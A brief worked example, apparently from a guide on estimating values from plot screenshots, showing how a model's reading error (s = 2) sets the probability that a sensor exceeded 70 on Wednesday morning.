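Suppose an incident report contains only a screenshot of the week plot, and the question is whether the sensor exceeded 70 on Wednesday morning. A test with known values gives $s$ = 2 and no bias. If the model reads the highest point as 77, the answer is almost certainly yes. If it reads 71, there is roughly a 31% chance that the sensor stayed below 70, and the next step is to ask the report's author for the data.
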